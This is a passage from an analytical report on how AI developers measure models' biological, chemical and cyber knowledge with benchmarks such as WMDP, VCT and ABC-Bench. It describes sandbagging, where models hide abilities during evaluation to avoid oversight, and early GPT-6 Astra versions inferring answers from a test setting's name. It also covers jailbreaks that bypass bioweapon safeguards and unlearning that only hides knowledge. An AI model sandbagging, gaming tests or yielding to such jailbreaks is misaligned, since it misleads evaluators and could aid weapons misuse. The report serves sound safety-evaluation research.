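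| Grok 4.6 | xAI, 2026 | 90.0 (87) | 85.3 (80) | 90.1 (87) |
| GLM-5.3 | Reflection AI, 2026 | – | 78.2 (71) | – |

Biology scores had the least room to rise because GPT-4 was already three-quarters of the way to a perfect score. Grok 4.6 scored a little over eight points higher, and some of that gain could come from the change in the questions. Chemistry is the better comparison because the two versions of its questions are almost identical. The gain there was more than 25 points, which is a real increase in what the best models know, even allowing for differences in scoring.

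The increase has not been steady. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found that when neither model reasoned before answering, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.7% in chemistry, almost eight points below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. xAI's previous model, Grok 4.5, scored 0.9 points higher than Grok 4.6 in biology and 2.0 points higher in chemistry. Those differences are about 11 questions in biology and eight in chemistry, too small to suggest a decline in knowledge. In cybersecurity, Grok 4.6 scored almost seven points higher than Grok 4.5.

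The open-weight models that Reflection AI tested scored between 58.6% and 78.2% in chemistry. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 came first, followed by Kimi K3 at 77%, and Beam scored 62.4%. The lowest score is about the same as GPT-4's in 2024. Reflection AI took the most probable letter as the answer without letting the models reason first, so its figures may understate what some of them could do in a conversation.

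*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also reports a human expert baseline of 43.3% in chemistry, or 24% after correcting for guesses. Every model in the table scores far above it. Gaps this large are common on tests that cover many specialisms, because models are trained on text about all of them, while a chemist knows only a few well.

Companies still base decisions partly on these scores. xAI treats its biology and chemistry tests, including WMDP, as evidence on whether a model has crossed the safety thresholds in its own framework. It concluded that Grok 4.6 was below them and that this indicated "limited actionable uplift" for someone already trained. The tests had no human participants, so they did not directly measure how much the model helps people. Reflection AI used several newer tests and a small trial with human participants to assess biological weapons, but WMDP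 was the only test of chemical knowledge in its assessment of chemical weapons. It warned that a high score does not by itself show that someone could make a chemical weapon, and it also drew on an outside evaluation. Even so, WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, which date from 2024, formed much of the basis for its decision that an open-weight model added no material chemical risk.

### The test on withheld questions

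The benchmark relies on the assumption that a model's yellow knowledge rises and falls with its red knowledge. Li and colleagues had one check on this, using 122 biology questions they had removed as too hazardous to publish, about 7% of the biology questions they would otherwise have released. They kept these as a private test and compared the results with those on the public questions.

Li and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B (7 billion parameters) and Yi-34B (34 billion), on both the public and the withheld questions. Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on the public biology questions and Yi-34B scored 76.3%, and their scores on the withheld questions were similar. After the team applied its unlearning method, the public scores fell to 29.3% and 30.9%, close to chance, and the withheld scores fell by about as much. The team concluded that WMDP was "a reasonable proxy for especially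 hazardous knowledge".

The result before unlearning is more informative than the one after. If models learned the specialised science around a weapon but not the more sensitive details, they should have done worse on the private questions, and these two did not. So the expert reviewers had not removed all the hard questions along with the dangerous ones. But with only 122 private questions, chance alone could produce a gap of eight or nine points between the two tests, so a true difference of five points could easily have gone unnoticed.

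The fall in scores on the withheld questions after unlearning is little evidence that they have any special connection to the public ones. Li and colleagues also gave the models MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects. Zephyr-7B's score in college biology hardly changed, which shows that the method had not broken the model. But its score in virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, and those were ordinary exam questions with nothing sensitive in them. If unlearning removed even introductory virology, scores on the withheld questions would be expected to fall with or without a special connection.

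Two models are also too few to show that public and private scores generally move together. Benchmarks are used to compare models, so a model that scores ten points higher on the public questions should also score about ten points higher on the private ones. Two models give only one such comparison. A convincing test would need perhaps 20 models of different sizes and from different developers, including some with almost equal public scores. A later version of the paper repeats the experiment with an improved unlearning method but reports the result only for Zephyr-7B. Both models were small by the standards of 2024, and the models that now score 90% may have a different balance of general and sensitive knowledge. Outsiders can't check this because the withheld questions remain private.

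The same team wrote the private and public questions in the same period, using the same four-option format. Similar scores on the two sets are evidence that the public set can stand in for more sensitive questions of the same kind. Li and colleagues went further, writing that they had shown models with lower WMDP scores to be "less capable for malicious use". But nobody in the experiment used a model to carry out a task, and no model had to explain a procedure or correct a mistake.

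Li and colleagues reported no results on withheld chemistry questions, so even this limited check is missing for chemistry. They also left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities. The link between a chemistry score and more dangerous chemical knowledge therefore depends on the judgement of the experts who chose the questions.

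## What a WMDP score does and does not show

Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score on WMDP, their benchmark, probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps that a weapon requires. Ho and Berg later took much the same view of biology benchmarks in general, calling a good result "highly ambiguous".

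The leading models now score around 90% on WMDP's biology questions, so it matters how much of a high score comes from memorisation and good guessing, and how much it reflects an ability to help someone make a weapon. It also matters whether a low score is good evidence that a model can't give such help.

### Knowing a fact and using it

Li and colleagues acknowledged that a model that has memorised a fact may be as likely to answer correctly as one that understands it. The problem is worst in biology, where many questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. Memorised facts can still be useful, so this matters less if the aim is to find out what information someone could get from a model. It matters more if people treat the score as evidence that the model could explain why an experiment failed. Li and colleagues suggested basing questions on papers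 published after a model's training data ends, but this would require new questions for each generation of models.

Models may also have memorised the test. Its questions and answers have been online since March 2024, so later models could have trained on them. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 other multiple-choice benchmarks and found that models tended to do better on questions that appear online. Some of the rise in WMDP scores since 2024 could come from models having seen the questions.

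Ho and Berg complained instead that many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz more than real laboratory work. They thought this might be because the benchmark's creators were mainly trying to support research on unlearning. Li and colleagues say that their biology questions cover some tacit knowledge, including how to troubleshoot experiments. Both descriptions could be accurate, because someone answering a troubleshooting question by choosing from four listed explanations doesn't have to notice that an experiment has gone wrong or think of the explanation unaided.

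Choosing an answer from a list is also easier for a model than producing it. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tried a method that strongly prevented a model from recalling harmful answers, but the model could still recognise them in multiple-choice questions. Sondej and Yang considered recognition much less harmful than recall. A person planning an attack would not have the correct answer to include among the options. Li and colleagues note that WMDP also does not measure whether a model would give its user the information in a helpful and timely way.

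No WMDP question requires a model to carry out a task with several steps. Cybersecurity is the easiest subject in which to test whether this matters, because testers can safely let models attack practice systems. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* includes two such tests of four models. One was Cybench, which has 40 exercises from professional hacking competitions. A model passed an exercise if it succeeded in any of ten attempts. The other used ten machines from Hack The Box, a training platform.

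| Model | WMDP cybersecurity score | Cybench exercises passed | Average share of steps completed on practice machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 | 53.7% |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 of 40 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 | 41.9% |

The model with the highest WMDP score passed the fewest Cybench exercises, and the model with the lowest score passed the most. On the practice machines, the models' ranking was close to their ranking on WMDP. But there the testers had told the models what kinds of weakness to look for, listed the intermediate steps and supplied the result of any step that a model failed. Even with this help, no model took over any machine. Knowledge may therefore help more when someone else has worked out the steps, which would fit Li and colleagues' warning about combining steps. Four models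 are too few to establish this, though, and a gap of four exercises out of 40 could easily be due to chance.

### Answering without the question

A model can also get WMDP questions right without knowing the answers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46% in biology. They also gave three language models only the four answer options, without the question, for each of the 1,273 biology questions. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, about twice the 25% expected from random guessing.

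All three models correctly answered the same 405 questions, or 31.8% of the set. Random guessing would have produced about 20 such questions. The best of the models, Llama 3.3, is unlikely to have succeeded by memorising the published test, because its reported training data ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

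Suppose a model gets those 405 right from the options alone and guesses on the rest. It would get another 217 right on average, for a total of 622 out of 1,273, or 49%. After the usual correction for guessing, its score would be 32% of the way from chance to perfect, without using the questions themselves. The table extends this calculation to higher scores, again assuming that the model gets all 405 right.

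| Score on all 1,273 questions | After the usual correction | Score on the 868 sturdier questions | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 32% | 25% | 0% |
| 60% | 47% | 41% | 22% |
| 75% | 67% | 63% | 51% |
| 90% | 87% | 85% | 80% |

Shortcuts therefore distort scores most in the lower half of the scale. A model that scores 60% may have less than half the knowledge that the usual correction suggests. Clues in the answer options cannot explain a score of 90%, because a model with that score must have got at least 85% of the more shortcut-resistant questions right.

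O'Brien and colleagues saw the effect in a small model of their own. It scored 52.8% on the full set, 73.3% on the 405 questions and 43.2% on the rest. They also had the model rate each possible answer separately, without seeing the list of choices. On the 1,076 questions that suit this format, it scored only about 36%.

Some of the 405 questions may still test knowledge. Balepur and colleagues describe two ways a model can answer from the options alone. It may pick the odd one out, which is a shortcut, or it may infer the question from the options and then answer it, which takes some knowledge of the subject. They count a question as flawed only if the model picks the right option but guesses the question wrong, and nobody applied this check to the 405.

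Another result in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that many of the 405 questions depend on biology. The team trained a version of its model on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. That version scored 49.1% on the 405 questions, 24 points below the ordinary model, but was only about nine points below it on the sturdier questions. If the 405 tested only exam technique, the filtering should have made little difference. Even so, 49.1% is almost twice the chance level, so some of the clues work for a model that knows little about the subject.

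O'Brien and colleagues added documents containing deliberate errors about biological threats to the last stage of training, hoping to further suppress the models' real knowledge. Instead, the filtered models' scores often rose. The team suspected that the documents had made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to exploit clues in the answers. If so, a model's score can rise without the model learning anything true.

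The evidence on the cybersecurity questions is much thinner. Sondej and Yang removed knowledge from a model, retrained it on other facts and checked which questions it could answer again. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which its accuracy rose, compared with one of seven others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. They also noticed that the wording gave some answers away. For example, the name of one software setting practically described what the setting did.

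### Scores near the top

Even an accurate test stops being useful for comparing models when they all do about equally well. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models, by default the best five, have statistically similar scores that are approaching the highest the test allows. If the scores are similar but not approaching that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, and the models may still have plenty of room to improve.

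WMDP's biology questions are at least close to saturation. xAI's last two models both scored about 90%, and the gap between them was under one point, smaller than the margin of error of about 1.7 points on each score with 1,273 questions. The highest achievable score is uncertain because it depends on how many answers in the key are wrong or disputed. If one in 20 were, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 95%. Ho and Berg already considered WMDP largely saturated in June 2025. Chemistry scores have more room to rise, at least among open-weight models, whose scores in Reflection AI's comparison were spread over almost 20 points.

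Once a benchmark is saturated, people assessing risk can't use it to see further progress. A new model could know far more about dangerous biology than the last one but score only two or three points higher, which a reader might put down to noise. A developer who reports that a new model scores no higher than existing ones has therefore shown very little if those models were already near the top.

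### When a low score misleads

A low score is reassuring only if the tester got the model's best performance. Meta's team tried several sets of standing instructions for each area and reported the highest result. Code World Model seemed to do best on written biology and chemistry tests with no such instructions. It and Llama 4 Maverick also sometimes gave answers in the wrong format, so the team used another language model to extract them. A tester who skipped this step would have marked those answers wrong and underestimated the models' knowledge.

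A model might also do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes models hiding their abilities during an evaluation, often to avoid further oversight. On WMDP, a model that avoided every correct answer it recognised would be easy to spot, because it would score far below the 25% expected from guessing, which requires knowing the answers. But a model that deliberately missed only half of the answers it recognised would look just like a weaker model. Scoring the probabilities a model assigns to the four answer letters gets around ordinary refusals but does not rule out sandbagging.

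WMDP measures only what is stored in a model, but a model with search tools can also use facts it looks up. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract, which a low WMDP score would not have predicted. But the team noted that a person who can search for a passage may not need a model to read it. The questions were also meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the result does not show that the model would have helped anyone.

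A score can also fall while the knowledge stays in the model. Li and colleagues used unlearning to lower a model's cybersecurity score, but further training on cybersecurity text raised it again. The model may have relearned the material, or it may never have lost it. Sondej and Yang describe how to distinguish these explanations by retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others. If the score recovers on facts that were not in the retraining, the model probably still had them. Sondej and Yang report that such recoveries are common, although some of the gain may just be better guessing.

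Finally, a low WMDP score is evidence only about the topics its questions cover. WMDP's developers deliberately left out the most sensitive topics. They warned that a fixed set of questions cannot anticipate new threats, and that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety after unlearning. A low score is therefore most reassuring when the model has not undergone unlearning and has been tested carefully without search tools. Few capable models that meet these conditions still score low.

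### The case for keeping it

Despite these weaknesses, WMDP has advantages over the alternatives. Because it is public, outsiders can run it at little cost on any model they can access, and repeat the test when a result looks odd. Ho and Berg called benchmarks the only evaluations then in use that allow easy numerical comparison between companies and over time. The discovery of the 405 questions is also a reason to publish tests, because nobody outside a company could have found the same flaw in a secret one.

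The benchmark's weaknesses also matter less if a high score is only used to flag a model for closer testing, as Li and colleagues suggested. Meta's assessment used WMDP in roughly this way, alongside private tests that were closer to harmful work. But this use requires a threshold, and Li and colleagues did not set one. A threshold of 50% in biology would flag models that could barely do better than guess from the answer options. A threshold of 80% would flag almost every leading model, so a developer might as well go straight to the harder tests.

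Li and colleagues defended the benchmark by noting that equipment may become easier to get, which is a fair reason to measure knowledge before the other barriers fall. But WMDP does not measure whether those barriers are falling, so the same score could become more worrying over time.

The benchmark may now be most useful for checking claims that a developer has removed hazardous knowledge from a model. If the model still scores 80%, the removal has failed, and any outsider with access to the model can demonstrate this in an afternoon. A drop to 25% is harder to interpret because the knowledge may be gone or only hidden, and finding out which takes much more work.

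## Harder tests of biological and chemical skill

Since 2024, test writers have tried to measure skills closer to those a person needs in a laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, wrote many of the tests that AI companies now report. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety and released in April 2025.

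### Questions with several correct answers

Each VCT question describes a laboratory scenario in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Virologists who had a PhD or were working towards one wrote the questions and reviewed each other's work. They left out explicitly hazardous material and aimed for practical problems whose answers are hard to find online.

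This format makes guessing nearly useless. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so a random selection is right between 6% and 0.1% of the time, compared with 25% on WMDP. Spotting one implausible option also helps less, because the model still has to judge all the others. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* suggests how much difference the format makes. On Meta's private test of laboratory knowledge, four models scored between 70% and 77% on the 200 questions with one correct answer, but only 29% to 42% on the 100 with several. Some of that drop could come from differences in subject matter.

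Experts find the format hard too. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities, but averaged 22.1%. Götting and colleagues, who introduced the test, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and beat 94% of the virologists.

A score twice as high doesn't require twice the knowledge, however. Suppose every question has seven statements and a person judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the rest. The chance of full credit is then q⁷. A score of 22% corresponds to judging about 81% of statements correctly, and a score of 44% to about 89%. Real questions don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows how strict scoring turns a modest advantage into a large one. Strict scoring is still defensible, since a single wrong judgement can ruin an experiment.

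Images also make the test harder. Researchers notice many laboratory problems by sight, and a written description may already give away part of the diagnosis. In the version of VCT that SecureBio released in July 2026, 172 of the 279 questions need an image. Some developers run only the other 107, so their scores don't measure how well a model diagnoses problems from images.

SecureBio has three related text-only tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions on practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on routine laboratory methods. Both use the same strict scoring as VCT. World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions about research problems that few specialists could solve. The model must write its own answers. When Reflection AI ran WCB, three language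 models graded each answer against an expert's explanation and marking scheme, and the majority decided the grade.

The table combines results from Meta, Reflection AI and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes scores that SecureBio measured.

| Test | Expert reference | gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025 | Best open-weight model in Reflection AI's comparison, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
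|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22% | 41% | 56% (GLM-5.2) | 58% |
| HPCT | 31% | 48% | 61% (Beam) | 66% |
| MBCT | 33% | 47% | 59% (Kimi K3) | – |
| WCB | 14% | – | 48% (Kimi K3) | 62% |

The columns are only roughly comparable. The open-weight models took VCT without the image questions, GPT-6 Astra's scores leave out questions it refused, and SecureBio has revised some of the tests. The tests are also short. Meta's margins of error on HPCT were eight or nine points, so the five open-weight models that scored 60% or 61% are effectively tied.

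These differences are much too small to explain the gap between models and experts. Code World Model has only 32 billion parameters and anyone can download it, yet it roughly matched the expert reference on VCT, HPCT and MBCT. The best open-weight models are also close enough to GPT-6 Astra on this kind of knowledge that safeguards on the leading closed models withhold little, except perhaps on the most specialised research questions.

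Ho and Berg considered VCT much more informative about biological risk than WMDP, because VCT deliberately covers practical knowledge for working with animal viruses. They were still sceptical of inferring uplift from any such test.

### Published and unpublished protocols

Finding a mistake in a protocol, the written instructions for an experiment, is a natural test of practical understanding. The research organisation FutureHouse included such a test, called ProtocolQA, in LAB-Bench. LAB-Bench is meant to show whether a model could be a useful research assistant, and it also covers reading figures, working with DNA sequences and finding facts in scientific papers. For each ProtocolQA question, the writers put an error into a published protocol and described the failed result. The model then chooses the correction from a list.

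In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon reports that Nova 2.0 Lite scored 49% on these questions, compared with 34% for the older Nova 1.0 Pro and 48% for Nova Premier.

OpenAI made ProtocolQA harder by removing the answer options from 108 questions, so the model has to propose the correction itself. It gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, and set its threshold at 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-6 Astra scored 41% in September 2026, which makes this one of the few written biology tests on which a leading model still falls short of strong experts. More than a year earlier, Ho and Berg had judged LAB-Bench largely saturated, partly on the basis of the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. Removing the options seems to have restored much of the difficulty.

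Ho and Berg's more basic objection to ProtocolQA was that an attacker could usually look up the correct published protocol, so there would be no planted error to find. They also doubted that the planted errors resembled the mistakes people make. The basic objection also applies to BioLP-Bench, an open-ended test from 2024 in which a model must ignore harmless changes to a protocol and find the one that would make it fail. The four models Meta tested on it scored between 12.5% and 25%.

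OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench partly answers this objection. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes it as a test of protocols that are not available online. PhD scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves. If they had adapted one from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, each describing a realistic mistake in technique and the failure that followed. OpenAI tested 12 other experts to set its threshold.

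OpenAI wrote another private test with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Its 60 multiple-choice questions cover tacit knowledge at every stage of creating a biological threat. Some answers should be known only to people who have tried the procedure. The threshold here is the experts' consensus score, calculated from their most common answer to each question.

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, adjusted for refusals |
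|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the unpublished protocols than on the published ones, the opposite of what one would expect if it were mostly repeating memorised text. The experts did much worse on the unpublished protocols, which accounts for a large part of the model's lead. The difference between the experts' scores on the two sets is uncertain because the panels had only 19 and 12 people.

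Refusals matter most on the tacit knowledge test. A score of 63.3% is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60. OpenAI's adjustment counts refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes, which adds the equivalent of 16 questions. An unrestricted version of the model could therefore score from 63% to 90%. If it did as well on those 16 questions as on the rest, it would score 86%, above the experts' consensus.

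OpenAI now thinks the tacit knowledge test may be saturated and TroubleshootingBench is approaching saturation, and is considering retiring both. By the end of 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute had reported that some models surpassed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting.

None of these tests measures manual skill. A question can show whether someone knows that a sample needs gentler handling, but not whether they can handle it gently. Ho and Berg call this bodily skill "somatic" tacit knowledge and consider its absence a weakness of the tests, but they also think critics may exaggerate its importance. Expert virologists don't seem to treat it as a much greater obstacle than the others, and some tacit knowledge can be put into words if someone asks the right question. On that view, a high score on a troubleshooting test should worry a sceptic a little more than a high score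 on WMDP, though it doesn't show how someone would perform in a laboratory.

### Tests in which the model does the work

The tests described so far end when the model gives an answer. An AI agent can also write programs, run them, search the web and correct its own mistakes. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, introduced a set of tasks that require these abilities. Companies had already been using the tasks since 2025. The full name is the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, and it has three parts:

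- In Fragment Design, the agent divides a DNA sequence into shorter pieces that a laboratory could order and join together.
- In Screening Evasion, the agent tries to get a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.
- In Liquid Handling Robot, the agent writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA.

Programs check most of the work, and the agent can receive partial credit. The tasks correspond to steps on a possible route to obtaining a hazardous sequence, though Liu and colleagues note that many other steps are missing.

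Biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience spent a total of 175 hours on the tasks, with up to five hours for each. They averaged 33% on Fragment Design, 22% on Screening Evasion and 20% on the robot task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94%, 78% and 100%. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, scored 96% on Fragment Design, but 39% on Screening Evasion and 51% on the robot task.

These differences probably exaggerate the models' advantage in biology. The biologists had to solve everything by writing code, while a specialist would normally design DNA fragments by hand or with dedicated software. All had at least two years of experience with the programming language, but some still lost marks through coding errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future experts should use their usual tools. The results still show that an agent can complete these jobs without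 a biologist who codes, which matters if such people are scarce.

Models did worst on Screening Evasion, which has no published protocol to follow, and refused it most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt and have no score, so the model with the highest published score may not be the most capable one. SecureBio later ran a harder version on an unrestricted GPT-6 Astra, which scored 73%, almost the same as an unrestricted GPT-5.6 Sol, and produced the first answer to earn full marks. SecureBio's expert reviewer questioned how efficient and reliable that answer would be in practice.

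Liu and colleagues tested the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high received photographs of the equipment and wrote programs for a robot, which a person loaded and ran. When a program failed to start, the person gave the model the error message and it corrected its mistake. All three experiments produced the intended DNA. This is a rare case of a benchmark result being confirmed with real materials, and the robot did pipetting that might otherwise have needed a skilled person. However, the test used a standard procedure, a commercial kit and harmless DNA, in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped.

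Agents have kept improving at longer tasks. In another SecureBio test, they rebuild biological AI models from the papers that describe them. The unrestricted GPT-6 Astra reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are relevant to the worry that coding agents could give less skilled people access to specialised biological models.

### Predicting experiments that nobody has published

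OpenAI uses different tests for its Critical threshold, which concerns new kinds of threat. The company obtained unpublished measurements from outside scientists and had models predict them, so the models could not look up the answers. The tasks cover changes to a human protein, the ability of animal viruses to enter cells, and the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. A fourth task, from an earlier set, covers the design of harmless viral shells used in gene therapy.

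Even without refusals, GPT-6 Astra fell short of all the preliminary thresholds for the three new tasks. It scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 for the protein and 0.45 against 0.75 for cell entry, and it also missed the threshold for evolution. On viral shells it scored 0.53 against 0.60. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the new thresholds and acknowledges that choosing them is difficult. A model that crossed one would be better at predicting biology but not necessarily able to design a weapon.

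Private tests can also leak information. In an older task, models had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target, without being told that there was only one. Some early versions of GPT-6 Astra inferred this from a setting in the test software whose name contained "single_true". The released model scored 0% anyway, and OpenAI has retired the test.

The company has since added more exploratory tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a given hypothesis. This test uses 21 private results from seven academics. In another, the model does as much as it can of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms.

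### What developers conclude from the scores

SecureBio saw no sudden advance in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model with "mixed changes" from its predecessors. VCT scores also show no sudden advance over a longer period. The best score rose by about 14 points between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and o3 had already scored twice the experts' average.

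Anthropic has become more definite since its precautionary decision on Claude Opus 4. In September 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the threshold for non-novel weapons but not the higher threshold for novel ones. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that the company's testing now concentrates on whether a model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. Anthropic offers the newer Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, partly because its biological ability could be used for harm, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

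This shift makes sense if easier tests no longer distinguish between models. It also means companies increasingly treat the lower threshold as settled, although the written tests they base this on don't measure uplift. Anthropic also runs trials with people, which are better evidence about uplift.

### Chemistry

Chemistry has no comparable range of tests. In 2026, Meta and Reflection AI each used WMDP as their only chemical benchmark, but at least five benchmarks for biology. A July 2026 system card from Anthropic has about one page on chemical risk and about nine on biological risk.

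A few other tests exist, but they measure rather different things:

- Amazon used a set of questions in which a model has to recognise a chemical from a picture of its structure, assess the hazard, and either answer accurately or refuse. Chemistry experts wrote the questions and the model answers.
- ChemSafetyBench, which *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) calls a pioneering work on chemical safety, has more than 30,000 items on how responsibly models handle hazardous chemicals.
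- CHEMRISK draws on databases of chemical structures and patents. In early results from *EAIRA* (2025), a study of how to evaluate AI research assistants, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 0.6 on tasks about making molecules.
- *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* combined WMDP with questions from two general science benchmarks on toxicity and chemical safety. It also found that most models complied with openly harmful chemical requests.

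Several of these tests measure knowledge and refusal together, which makes them less useful for judging a jailbroken model. Frequent refusals can hide a great deal of knowledge, as they did on OpenAI's tacit knowledge test.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* concluded from high scores across many models that AI was "effectively lowering barriers" to chemical weapons, but the evidence is too thin to support that. Its strongest comparison is that leading models beat human experts on WMDP's chemistry questions. Those questions have no practical component, so the result supports little beyond the claim that models know a lot of relevant chemistry. The lack of better tests is equally a problem for developers who want to show that their models are safe, because a modest WMDP score doesn't show whether a model can diagnose a failed reaction.

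Developers' priorities explain part of the imbalance. OpenAI, for example, relies on its biological results as indicators for chemistry too. This is questionable because skill at growing viruses has little to do with making and handling a toxic chemical.

The supply of test writers is probably another reason. SecureBio and other biosecurity groups produce tests that any developer can adopt, and chemistry seems to have no similarly influential group. Many virologists work openly with dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines and treatments, so they can write questions from experience. The Chemical Weapons Convention strictly limits work with the most dangerous chemicals, so fewer people have direct experience with them, and those who do find it harder to publish what they know.

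A better chemical test is still possible despite both problems. Chemists could write up unpublished procedures for harmless compounds, add realistic mistakes and have other chemists set a baseline, much as OpenAI's biologists did for TroubleshootingBench.

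## What a jailbreak releases, and whether the knowledge can be removed first

A model's score on a biology test matters for misuse only if an attacker can get answers of the same quality. With most commercial models, the attacker must first jailbreak the model, which may make its answers worse. Some researchers have measured how much worse the answers get. Others have tried to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model so that a jailbreak can't release it.

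### Refusal, bypass and usefulness

A model's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it declines when asked directly, and its bypass rate is the share it answers when someone uses a jailbreak. Neither rate measures how useful the answers are, which depends on whether they are correct and whether they help the person do anything.

News reports about jailbreaks mostly cover whether safeguards can be bypassed. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that researchers at the technology company Cisco had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In September, the BBC reported that the security firm Mindgard had done the same with two Kimi models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026). Constantin also mentioned biology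 experts who judged some of ChatGPT's answers about poisons "dangerously accurate". This suggests those answers were correct, but doesn't show whether the people asking could have found the same facts elsewhere.

A jailbreak can have a high bypass rate and still provide very little uplift. Suppose someone needs correct answers to 100 technical questions. An unrestricted version of the model would get 80 right. The ordinary version, when jailbroken, answers 95 and gets 57 of those (60%) right. The same person would have found 55 correct answers with a search engine. The bypass rate is 95%, but the model added only two correct answers. It also gave 38 wrong answers, and the person may not be able to tell which they are.

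Errors do more damage when a task has several steps. If a plan needs ten correct answers in a row, a model that is right 80% of the time gets all ten right about 11% of the time. A model that is right 60% of the time does so about 0.6% of the time. This assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, so it exaggerates the effect on a careful user, but a novice is the least likely to notice the errors.

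Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the loss of accuracy a name and a formula:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

"Accuracy before" is the model's score without any refusals, and "accuracy after" counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. In the invented example, the tax is (80 − 60) ÷ 80, or 25%. Leaving out unanswered questions keeps the tax separate from the bypass rate.

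Judging a jailbroken model's instructions for a real weapon takes rare expertise, and the grader also needs to know how well the model would have done without the jailbreak. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They instructed or trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get the models to answer. The 1,000 biology questions came from WMDP. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own safeguards and reworded school maths problems to mention things like bombs. They also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions to check whether the odd wording itself affected the answers.

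Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy by almost nothing, but the worst reduced accuracy in maths by 92%. How often a jailbreak worked had no clear relationship to how much it reduced accuracy, so a tester can't estimate one from the other. Some jailbreaks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer over 99% of the reworded problems but reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. In one case, a jailbroken model explained its working in detail but answered 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20. A reader who judged the response by its confidence and detail would have counted it as a dangerous success.

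The tax on WMDP questions can look smaller than it is because a model can guess some answers correctly. Llama 3.1 70B scored 79.2% on the biology questions without a jailbreak. If a jailbreak wiped out everything the model knew, the model would still score about 25% by guessing, and the formula would give a tax of 68%. In maths, where guessing hardly ever works, the same damage would give a tax close to 100%.

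### Stronger models lose less

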